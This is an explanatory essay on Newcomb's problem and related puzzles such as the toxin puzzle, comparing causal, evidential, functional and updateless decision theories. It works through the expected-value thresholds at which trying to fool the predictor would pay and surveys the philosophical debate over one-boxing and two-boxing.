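# Should a Rational Agent Settle for Less When Winning More Means Fooling a Predictor?

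## What does the player give up by settling, and how likely must fooling the predictor be to pay?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on things outside the agent's control. Usually those things have no connection with the choice, just as whether it rains does not depend on who takes an umbrella. In a smaller set of problems, a predictor forecasts the choice of an agent, called the player, and sets the payoffs based on that forecast.

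Newcomb's problem is the best-known member of this family. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). The player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The player knows all of this, and nothing the player does now can change what the box contains.

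| | Predictor expected one-boxing (box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes the opaque box only** | $1,000,000 (matched outcome) | $0 |
| **Player takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 (fooling outcome) | $1,000 |

A player who settles leaves the transparent box and aims for the matched outcome, in which the player one-boxes, as the predictor expected, and gets $1 million. The fooling outcome is worth $1,000 more, but it arises only if the player two-boxes when the predictor expected one-boxing. A player who two-boxes as predicted gets $1,000, and a player who one-boxes when the predictor expected two-boxing gets nothing. Compared with fooling the predictor, settling gives up $1,000 on top of a million, or a tenth of one percent.

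The table supports two opposite arguments. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, so it seems better whatever the opaque box contains. Decision theorists call this dominance. But a good predictor is rarely wrong, so one-boxers usually get $1,000,000 and two-boxers usually get $1,000. In 1974 Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick, who reported on the readers' letters. Of the first 148 that tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The rest proposed cheating or rejected the premises.

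Nozick thought it too simple to treat two-boxing as an attempt to outwit the predictor, as many of the one-boxers who wrote in did. Someone who takes both boxes because of dominance is not trying to fool anybody. They fully expect to get only $1,000, but they take both boxes because their choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. A player who hopes to collect $1,001,000 also needs a reason to think that this particular forecast will be wrong.

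### In what sense does a one-boxer cooperate?

One-boxing is literally cooperation with the predictor only if the predictor wants something, and the table gives it no payoffs. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that the whole arrangement could run automatically, with a computer sending a pulse of current to a machine that loads the box. Nobody would need to form any belief about the player, and the accuracy of the prediction would make no difference to the machine.

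The word comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two separated people each do better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis restated the dilemma with the payoffs from Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves his thousand. If both leave it, both get $1,000,000. If both take it, both get $1,000. If only one takes it, he gets $1,001,000 and his partner gets nothing. For each prisoner, these are the four payoffs in the table above, with the partner's choice in place of the forecast. Lewis concluded that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. A partner who thinks much as the player does serves as a predictor, perhaps a poor one, because his choice is evidence of what the player will choose.

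Newcomb's problem matches the prisoner's dilemma only in the player's payoffs. A prisoner who defects on a cooperator costs him a million, but Newcomb's problem mentions no loss to the predictor when a two-boxer fools it. Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, emphasized this kind of difference. On her account, cooperation attracts people in the dilemma because the two prisoners together have a causal power over the outcome they agree on. One-boxing may appeal to people because they assume, naturally but without warrant, that they share such a power with the predictor. Some predictors in the literature do have something at stake, so cooperating with them is cooperation in the ordinary sense. One example is FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if and only if it can establish that its opponent will cooperate with it.

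Repeating the game would also change the problem. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, adopts Lewis's mapping and concludes that a player should one-box if the game recurs indefinitely and two-box if it happens once. The standard problem happens once, so the player has no reputation to protect and no later game to consider, and any case for settling has to come from this one choice.

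### Four theories and their advice

Four theories of rational choice are relevant to the problem. Under all of them, the player multiplies the value of each possible result of an option by its probability, adds these products, and picks the option with the highest total. The theories differ in which probabilities the player should use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on its being done, written E(V | a) for an act *a* and a result of value V. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes this as choosing the act one would be glad to hear one had taken. An agent who learns that they have one-boxed learns that the opaque box is very probably full, so EDT recommends taking one box.

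Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The quantity is now E(V | do(a)), where "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting the act by hand and recomputing only what lies causally downstream of it. The forecast lies upstream. So let p be the player's probability that the box is full, and keep it the same for both acts:

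- one-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

For any value of p, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. But a competent predictor can follow this argument too, so a player who obeys CDT typically finds the opaque box empty. Some players may be able to precommit, which means binding oneself to an act before the moment of choice. Yudkowsky notes that a binding resolution to take only the opaque box, if made before the forecast, *causes* the predictor to fill it, so CDT favours making that resolution.

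*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and recommends choosing as if the choice fixed that output everywhere the function is computed or predicted. The paper compares this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines one giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048 should imagine the other's answer changing too. Similarly, because the predictor has an accurate model of the player's procedure, a player who imagines the procedure ending in "take both" must also imagine a forecast of "take both" and an empty box. FDT therefore recommends taking one box, without implying that anything travels back in time.

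FDT gives the same advice as EDT in Newcomb's problem, but the two differ in the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Standard EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking. A lesion contains no model of the smoker's reasoning, so under FDT the correlation gives no reason to abstain. Yudkowsky and Soares admit a serious gap in FDT, which is that they have no general method for working out what else would be different if a function had an output that it does not in fact have. Their formal version needs those dependencies as an input.

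Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Its later form recommends acting on the best *policy*, a complete plan that assigns an action to each possible observation, as judged by the beliefs one held before observing anything. In Newcomb's problem, the player sees nothing before choosing that would reveal the forecast, so a policy is just an act, and UDT recommends taking one box.

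When an agent observes something before acting, it can matter whether it chooses a whole policy, meaning an action for each possible observation, or evaluates each action separately. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent that sees the result of a coin flip and then chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of the same agent, shown the other side of the coin, chooses differently. The original version of UDT evaluated each action separately and could get only $10, depending on the agent's prior beliefs, while choosing a whole policy always yields $20.

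### How accurate must the predictor be?

Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the standard sums:

- one-boxing: R × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

They are equal when 2R × 1,000,000 = 1,001,000, that is, when R = 0.5005.

| Accuracy R | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
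|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

EDT and FDT therefore favour one-boxing even when the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. (These figures don't apply to CDT, because they let the probability of a full box vary with the act.) Lewis gave the general rule that one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when the predictor's accuracy exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the side payment divided by the prize, here 0.001. If the predictor's accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, the average of the two accuracies must exceed this threshold. Neal works out the case in which the prize is ten times the side payment, and the threshold rises to only 0.55.

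Intuition does not follow the arithmetic very closely. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6, though the expected payoff from taking one box is $199,000 higher. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong and that many people would take one box, although Neal would take both in any version of the problem that is possible with present technology.

The calculations assume that R applies to the player. Neal states this condition explicitly: nothing the player knows may bear on whether the predictor is right about *this* choice. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a player might suspect that he is among the 10% of players the predictor gets wrong. At 99.99%, that is much harder to believe. Anyone who tries to fool the predictor is claiming to be such an exception, and if he is wrong, he ends up with less than he would have by settling.

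### When does fooling pay?

Start with the case most favourable to settling, in which a player who sincerely one-boxes is certain to get the million. The alternative is some scheme for getting the predictor to expect one-boxing and then taking both boxes. Say the scheme works with probability q. Success brings $1,001,000 and failure brings $1,000, so the scheme is worth

q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000 + q × 1,000,000.

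The expected payoff from trying to fool the predictor exceeds $1,000,000 only if q, the probability of success, is greater than 0.999. The threshold is this high because success adds only $1,000 to the $1,000,000 the player would have had anyway, while failure costs $999,000.

These figures weight every dollar equally. For most people, an extra thousand dollars matters less on top of a million than on top of nothing, so the scheme is even less attractive. If value grows with the square root of the money won, for instance, the break-even point rises to about 0.9995.

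Now let the million be uncertain. Suppose that a sincere one-boxer finds the box full with probability s, so that settling is worth s × 1,000,000. The scheme then pays when

q > s − r.

If sincere one-boxers find the box full 99% of the time, the scheme must work more than 98.9% of the time to earn more on average. A less reliable predictor lowers the success rate the scheme needs, but the scheme must still reduce the chance of a full box by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Only a larger side payment widens that margin.

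| Side payment (prize $1,000,000) | Needed if settling is certain to bring the million | Needed if settling brings it 99% of the time | Needed if settling brings it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 89.9% |
| $10,000 | 99% | 98% | 89% |
| $100,000 | 90% | 89% | 80% |
| $500,000 | 50% | 49% | 40% |

EDT and CDT differ in the probabilities used in this inequality. A player with no special trick who takes both boxes fools the predictor exactly when it errs, so for EDT q is 1 − R and s is R. Substituting these values gives Lewis's threshold again. Under CDT, the probability of a full box is the same for both acts, so q equals s and the condition holds for any side payment above zero. The dispute is over whether a player about to take both boxes may assume the box is as likely to be full as it would be for someone about to take one.

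A player who hopes to fool the predictor needs some reason to think it can be done, and three methods might supply one. The first is to change plan after the forecast. Some of Gardner's correspondents meant to decide sincerely on one box while the predictor was examining them, and hoped to switch at the last minute. Nozick commented that they "gave the predictor too little credit". The second is to choose at random, which leaves no settled decision to predict. Nozick's version of the problem blocks this by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise, a restriction that Neal finds unmotivated. The third is to compute the prediction and respond to it. This requires a player with more computing power than the predictor, as in the variant that *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* calls "agent simulates predictor".

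## If the predictor is almost never wrong, is the larger payoff a reason not to settle?

Few two-boxers would say that it is. They take both boxes for the sake of the $1,000 in the transparent box, and they would do so even if nobody had ever won $1,001,000. Their dominance argument has three steps:

1. When the player chooses, the opaque box is either full or empty, and neither choice can change which it is.
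2. Full or empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
3. The player should therefore take both, and need not know whether the box is full.

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, retold the story in a way that makes step 1 vivid. A psychologist stops someone on the way to the bank on Monday and offers them $1,000. He explains that last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into their account if he expected them to refuse the offer, and nothing if he expected them to accept. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likes this version because it shows plainly that refusing the $1,000 doesn't change what is in the account. Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, accepts the money. She knows she is the type who takes it, assumes the psychologist knows this too, and concludes that she was never going to get more than $1,000.

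One-boxers reject step 3. Dominance reasoning fails when the act bears on which case holds. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she would enjoy the evening more if she didn't study. She is mistaken, because studying affects whether she passes. Causal decision theorists accept dominance reasoning as long as the act has no *causal* bearing on which case holds, and Newcomb's problem meets that condition. Evidential decision theorists also require that the act not be *evidence* about which case holds. Newcomb's problem fails this condition, because taking both boxes is strong evidence that the opaque one is empty.

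For a causal decision theorist, the predictor's accuracy makes no difference to the argument. Gibbard and Harper, who set out an early version of the theory in 1978, allowed for even an infallible predictor. Suppose a player takes both boxes. On their reading, if he had taken only one, the predictor would still have forecast both, because the forecast was already in the past. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether ordinary English works like this. If a man who insists on eight hours' sleep got up at eight, it seems true that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But the paper lets Gibbard and Harper define their conditional as they please, so the dispute doesn't depend on how English conditionals work.

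### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers reply by pointing to how much richer they end up. If two-boxers are so smart, the taunt goes, why ain'cha rich?

Lewis, a two-boxer, answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that he and his friends never had any choice about the million: "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had." He borrowed Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to say "pre-rewarded", to avoid suggesting that one-boxing causes the million to be there. Elga's satirical play *Newcomb University* makes fun of this kind of answer. In it, children, animals and freshmen are safe from certain electrical outlets, and only experts in avoiding shocks stick their fingers in and get shocked.

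In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky denies that the predictor rewards irrationality. He can imagine a being that rewards people for having a certain gene, or only for choosing by a particular method, such as picking whichever option comes last in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor fills the box for anyone it expects to one-box, however they reach that choice. Greene agrees, and reads Lewis, Gibbard and Harper as making only the weaker claim that the predictor rewards a predicted choice which happens to be irrational. On that reading, two-boxers can't use the moral until they have shown, on other grounds, that one-boxing is irrational.

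Lewis noticed something similar. He had hoped that both sides could accept the moral, whatever rationality turned out to be, and he tested this by imagining a predictor that leaves a million only for players it expects to choose irrationally *by EDT's standard*. Suppose that one-boxing is irrational. Then the predictor fills the box for expected one-boxers, so one-boxing is strong evidence of a million, which makes it rational by EDT's standard. Supposing that two-boxing is irrational leads to the same contradiction. If the two choices tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing then wins by $1,000, so they do not tie. The reversed problem is therefore impossible. An evidential decision theorist can't be confident, while choosing, that the irrational choice will bring the riches, and so has no need to accept the moral, a result Lewis called a standoff.

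In Joyce's book, a one-boxer named Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type to refuse the smaller prize. Rachel can admit that she does. On Joyce's account, she is wishing for Irene's options, which are better than her own, and she can do that without approving of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky finds this intolerable. He holds that a rational agent might envy someone's genes but never their mere choice, since anyone can simply make the choice they envy, and he thinks Irene's choice was open to Rachel all along.

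### Which players should be compared?

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends Joyce's side with a case he calls Bluecomb. A reliable observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the player seems to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000 each time. Green takes both and makes $1,000. Nobody would say that Blue chooses better, since Blue gives up $1,000 a month. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan. One-boxers tend to have the neural property that the scan detects, and he attributes their wealth to that property rather than to good judgment.

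The analogy isn't fully neutral. Players in Bluecomb already know their own eye colour, so taking one box gives them no further evidence about the contents, and Wells notes that EDT recommends taking both boxes in that case. In Newcomb's problem, however, the player's choice reveals whether the scan found the property. The analogy therefore won't persuade someone who thinks this evidence should count.

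Schwarz argues in *Why ain'cha rich?* that players face the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the opaque box. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, groups players who have the same information when they choose. Defenders of FDT use a broader grouping, as a version of the problem with two transparent boxes illustrates. The predictor works as before, but the player sees the contents before choosing. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, and their followers usually find the million missing. FDT recommends taking one box, and its followers usually find the million and leave the $1,000 behind.

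| Players must share | Who is richer when one box is opaque | Who is richer when both are transparent |
|---|---|---|
| The same box contents (Schwarz) | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| The same information (Ahmed) | One-boxers | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| The same kind of problem, whatever they see (FDT) | One-boxers | One-boxers |

Schwarz supports his grouping by analogy with first-class passengers, who are all rich but didn't become rich by buying the ticket. Ahmed has objected that nobody can justify holding the contents fixed without assuming CDT's view. Schwarz concedes this, but replies that Ahmed can't justify his own grouping without assuming EDT's view, and that defenders of FDT have the same problem. He concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question.

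Ahmed's grouping also has the strange consequence that a player may pay to avoid free information. Wells describes a version in which the player may look into the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. A player who follows EDT knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. With a 90% reliable predictor, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. But at any lower fee, she still ends up richer on average than a player who follows CDT and looks.

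Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* looks for a fair comparison through a dialogue between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. Chloe first tries to equalise their opportunities by asking how each would do over many rounds with the same contents. Erica objects, while discussing a related game with two doors, that this compares a player the predictor can predict with one it can't. Her objection also applies to the boxes. If the opaque box is full in 90% of rounds, a player who always takes both averages $901,000, but the predictor has misjudged her nine times out of ten. A two-boxer has no reason to expect this from a predictor that is right 90% of the time.

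Chloe gives up on equal opportunities and proposes to count only the wealth that a choice *creates*, meaning what it adds compared with the alternative in the same circumstances. By this measure, two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys $1,000. She compares the one-boxer to an heir, whose fortune is little evidence of how well he invests. This is a principled way to separate riches from rationality, but in another game in the dialogue it favors the choice that earns less on average. One envelope, Y, holds $20. The other, X, holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. With 90% accuracy, players who take X average $10 and players who take Y always get $20. Chloe's standard requires X, because taking X forgoes only $10 on average, while taking Y forgoes $70. She therefore averages half as much as Erica, who takes Y, and has to call that the rational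 result.

### Can one-boxers be the poor ones?

Wells wants a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and the followers of EDT still do worse. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and gets the same contents either way, so paying looks like a plain waste. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and has set a light according to this rule:

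| | Predictor expected her to take it free | Predictor expected her to pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheque in the box** | Light on | Coin toss |
| **Bill in the box** | Coin toss | Light off |

She may look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Suppose she follows EDT, trusts the predictor completely and looks. If the light is on, paying is evidence that the predictor expected her to pay, in which case the box must hold the cheque and she is sure to gain $3,000. If she takes the box free, she has a one-in-three chance of getting the bill and gains about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, she is sure to lose $4,000 by taking the box free, but loses about $3,667 on average by paying. So she pays $3,000 whatever she sees. Before looking, though, she expects to lose $2,000 on average if she pays and to gain $1,000 on average if she takes the box free. She therefore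 spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box free, and loses an average of $1,000 a round. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box free, and gains an average of $1,000 a round.

An evidential decision theorist could do just as well as a causal decision theorist if she could commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells answers that the causal decision theorist can't commit herself in advance either, and makes money anyway.

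Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described any decision problem in which his main claim is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from Wells's example. In each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT, though the EDT followers typically have better opportunities. He adds a case in which both groups have the same opportunities and followers of CDT end up poorer. Ahmed and Wells therefore disagree even about whether Wells's example is a single well-defined problem, and neither side has a case that the other accepts.

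Schwarz uses a simpler example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. A perfect predictor tells the player beforehand whether her bet will win. Whichever she hears, EDT favours the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Followers of EDT therefore lose 70 cents a game on average, while followers of CDT bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents. Ahmed answers that, given what the player has just heard, the Red Sox bet does have the better expected return. Schwarz thinks this judges EDT by its own standard. Wells would welcome a case against EDT but thinks this argument is subtly unsound.

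### Testing theories instead of acts

A "success-first" decision theory starts from results and works back to principles. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) complained that standard theories lead us to expect rational agents to sometimes do worse than they would if they were irrational. In a later paper, Greene turned this complaint into a method modelled on drug trials. The experimenter changes one thing, holds fixed whatever that thing does not cause, and measures how much money results.

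In Newcomb's problem, the better choice depends on what the experimenter changes. If the experimenter changes the player's act while holding the forecast fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead changes the theory the player uses, starting before the forecast, players whose theory recommends one box earn the million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so on Greene's account a person can think in causal terms throughout and still favour one-boxing. The method doesn't always agree with EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the theory affects the lesion, so smoking is the better choice. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, followers of EDT end up as poor as followers of CDT, and one-boxers do best.

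Greene accepts a problem as a test only if it is fair, meaning that its payoffs depend on what the player does or would do and not on the procedure used to decide. If a demon killed everyone who used CDT, their deaths would not count against CDT, just as a flu drug would not be discredited if someone poisoned the patients who took it.

The approach has trouble when the predictor made its forecast before the player was born, because the player's theory cannot have influenced the forecast. Greene concedes that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the player. Earlier success-first theories, including Gauthier's theory of rational dispositions, have related difficulties. McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to a plan adopted earlier, but a player who first hears of the forecast when the boxes appear has had no chance to adopt one, and so takes both. Meacham's theory recommends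 the strategy that players would have bound themselves to given their initial beliefs. On a causal reading, its advice depends on how probable it is, given those beliefs, that the forecast has yet to be made, which is hard to settle for someone with no evidence. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the difficulty, because it does not rely on causation or time.

Two-boxers can accept every result of these experiments. Schwarz says everyone agrees that a player who could choose before the forecast should choose to be a one-boxer, but he denies that Newcomb's problem offers that choice. Success-first theorists must explain why an agent should act on the theory it was best to have had, even after that theory's benefits have arrived. Greene argues that rationality should not be a handicap when beliefs, abilities and luck are equal. That will persuade only those who don't count the contents of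 the box as luck.

### Is the fooling outcome an option?

Some two-boxers grant that it is better to be the sort of person who one-boxes, but argue that it would be better still to be someone whom the predictor expects to one-box and who then takes both boxes. One-boxers answer that the problem as described almost rules out such a person, because the predictor is almost never wrong. The larger payoff matters only to a player with good reason to think he can outsmart the predictor, and knowing the predictor's record suggests he can't. Whether anyone ever has such a reason depends on the details, which Neal explores through realistic scenarios.

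The one-boxers have the stronger argument here. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a two-boxer wins $1,001,000 about once in a hundred rounds. He can take both boxes every time, but he can't choose to take both only when the predictor expects him to take one, because he can't tell which rounds those are. Wells borrows a strict test from the philosopher John Pollock, under which something counts as an option only if the agent is certain of bringing it about if she tries. A two-boxer is far from certain of fooling the predictor, so fooling it is not an option by this test.

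This weakens the case for two-boxing less than it may seem to. If the predictor ever errs, the matched outcome fails Pollock's test too, since a one-boxer may find the box empty. Only the acts of one-boxing and two-boxing pass, and the dominance argument is a comparison of just those two. The idea that a player should hold out for $1,001,000 as if it were on offer does fail.

Lewis's defence also requires that the two-boxer could not have got the million. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, describes a case where that is hard to maintain. It adapts Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments about free will, in which someone is ready to control what a person does but never has to intervene. Jones can press button M, which does nothing, or button O, which pays him $1,000. A chip in his brain monitors for a pattern that always occurs shortly before anyone chooses M, and sometimes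 occurs before O as well. If the chip detects the pattern, an onlooker called Black resets the machine so that either button also pays $1,000,000. Jones knows all this. He presses O, the pattern never occurs, and he gets $1,000.

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with M in place of one-boxing. Nobody was stopping Jones from pressing M, and Black had made sure that Jones could not press M without getting the million. Ahmed infers that Jones could have got the million, so he cannot excuse his poverty by saying that he never had the opportunity. EDT favours M unless Jones thinks the pattern precedes at least 99.9% of presses of O. A scheme for fooling the predictor must beat the same threshold when settling is certain to pay.

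Ahmed's conclusion depends on the common view of Frankfurt's cases that a person can lose an opportunity because someone stands ready to block it, even if the blocker never acts. A two-boxer who rejects that view can keep Lewis's defence. A two-boxer can also keep it by insisting that Jones could not have pressed M at that moment without the pattern in his brain, though Ahmed considers this objection and rejects it.

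Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, point out that both sides can use the taunt. A two-boxer can ask a one-boxer who has just won a million, "If you're so clever, why ain't you richer?" The one-boxer can answer, in Lewis's style, that the extra thousand goes only to the irrational, who seldom get the million as well. Neither reply answers the question that came before it. Joyce had already called Irene's "why ain't you rich?" nonresponsive, because Rachel had asked her why she left the $1,000.

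Bourne and Caddick Bourne think that missing out makes a player absurd, which is different from being irrational. They imagine someone who rejects superstition, walks under a ladder against a friend's advice, and promptly falls over, loses his keys down a drain and sees a car crush his hat. He looks ridiculous even though his choice was sensible. In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer looks too stubborn to collect a million, and the one-boxer looks like someone who turned down free money, or even turned it down for an empty box if the predictor was wrong. Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude that such cases cannot show which decision theory is correct. If they are right, a one-boxer who goes home without the extra $1,000 may look absurd but has been given no reason to choose differently.

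## Can the player be read as a one-boxer and then take both boxes?

A player who copies Gardner's correspondents and plans to switch after the forecast must really intend to take one box, because a good predictor would detect a pretence. But he must also expect to take both, because otherwise he has no plan for winning the extra $1,000. A sincere last-minute change of mind avoids this conflict, but he can't arrange one in advance, and a predictor who knows him well may predict it.

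### Intending to drink a toxin

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case in which payment depends only on intention. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will reach her account tomorrow morning, hours before she is due to drink, and she will still be free to change her mind.

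Her first plan is to intend to drink, collect the million and leave the vial alone. This fails because someone who plans to change her mind after midnight does not intend to drink. At most, Kavka says, she intends to intend to. Her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests giving herself an outside reason to drink, for instance by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and forgetting the terms. The mother then remembers Newcomb's problem and looks for evidence that only people who drink get the money, but nobody has received the offer before. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters over and over that she will drink the toxin.

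Kavka thinks she has trouble intending to drink the toxin because an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. If it were a command she gave herself, she could give it at midnight and collect the money. The million dollars gives her a reason to *intend* to drink, but tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Reasons for acting limit what she can intend, much as evidence limits what a person can believe.

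A less reliable scanner wouldn't remove this difficulty. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) models the offer with a lie detector in place of the scanner and puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70% to 80%. At 75%, the detector would classify as true three in four sincere statements and one in four lies, so sincerity would still be worth $500,000 on average. But she would still need to be sincere. Wapner finds that the course of action the model recommends is irrational, which makes the model useless to a rational player.

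Switching is harder in Newcomb's problem than in the toxin puzzle. Kavka's scanner detects whether someone intends to drink the toxin, and doesn't forecast whether she will. If she sincerely had the intention at midnight but changed her mind at noon, she would keep her million and the scanner would have made no mistake. Newcomb's predictor forecasts the act, so a player who somehow managed to form the intention to take one box would also have to keep the predictor from foreseeing that he would abandon it.

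### Playing against oneself

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks that a player who plans to be read as a one-boxer and then take both boxes is trying to outguess himself. He is responding to Simon Burgess, who defends two-boxing and treats the player's brain state at the time of the scan as the common cause of the forecast and the choice. Burgess points out that a player who has not yet been scanned can influence that state by committing to one box. Slezak replies that this separates the commitment from the real choice, and that a reliable predictor would base its forecast on the real choice. He compares the plan to Somerset Maugham's story of a servant who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night.

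In Slezak's analysis, Newcomb's problem is a prisoner's dilemma in which the predictor serves as a mirror and the other prisoner is the player himself. He writes the player's predicament as two statements:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts.
- The predictor predicts whatever I choose.

Together, they imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose. No choice can make that true, just as no truth value fits the sentence "This sentence is false". Slezak concludes that Newcomb's problem has no right answer and that the contest between causal and evidential decision theory is a mistake.

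That conclusion is too strong. The contradiction depends on the first statement, which is true only of a player set on defying the forecast. Someone who takes one box, or takes both because of dominance, contradicts nothing when the predictor is right. The predictor in Slezak's version is also right only 95% of the time, so even a defiant player could sometimes succeed. Slezak shows only that nobody can have a working policy of doing the opposite of what a *perfect* predictor forecasts.

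He also proposes a way to run the problem in a laboratory. Electrodes on the scalp pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding. During that interval, a computer connected to them could forecast the choice and fill the opaque box or leave it empty. A subject who hoped to change his plan after the forecast would have less than half a second to do so, and would not yet know that he had made a plan.

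### Is the choice the last part of a longer act?

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, accept that the best result would come from convincing the predictor and then taking both boxes. Their predictor is Cassandra, a game show oracle who interviews each contestant beforehand and is right 99% of the time. They imagine a "second-guessing" contestant who convinces herself she will take one box. When the time comes, she reasons that if she was convinced, Cassandra must have been too, and so she takes both. But someone who is going to reason this way differs from someone who isn't, and Cassandra is good at spotting such differences. If every contestant tried it, Cassandra would still be right 99% of the time.

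Viger and colleagues compare a decision to a golf swing. Golf instructors insist on a good follow-through, although the ball has already left the club by then. The follow-through can't affect the ball, but a swing that is going to end badly also strikes the ball badly. Suppose a golfer with a sore shoulder reasons by dominance that, whether or not she has hit the ball well, stopping now will spare her shoulder. If she plays by this argument, she will hit one bad shot after another. Viger and colleagues regard everything from the interview to the taking of the boxes as a single process of this kind, which the player's rationality holds together. A rational person's beliefs, intentions and choices cohere over time, so the psychology that Cassandra examines also produces the later choice.

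Viger and colleagues therefore deny that a one-boxer who won the million would have won $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, which most two-boxers take for granted. Lewis would assess that claim by holding the past fixed and imagining a tiny miracle just before the choice. They answer that the miracle would turn a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last instant, against her whole psychological history, and that this would make her choice irrational. Their one exception is a friend whom Cassandra never interviewed and who plays in the contestant's place because the contestant has fallen ill. They think the friend should take both boxes, because her choice is independent of the forecast.

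This explains well why planned switching fails, but it is a weaker argument for taking one box. Causal decision theorists already agree that the player's character causes both the forecast and the choice. They also accept a common cause in the smoking lesion problem, and still recommend smoking. A golfer who *could* reliably stop just after hitting the ball would have no reason to follow through, and two-boxers think a player standing in front of the boxes is in that position. Viger and colleagues themselves say that the final choice doesn't cause the million to be there.

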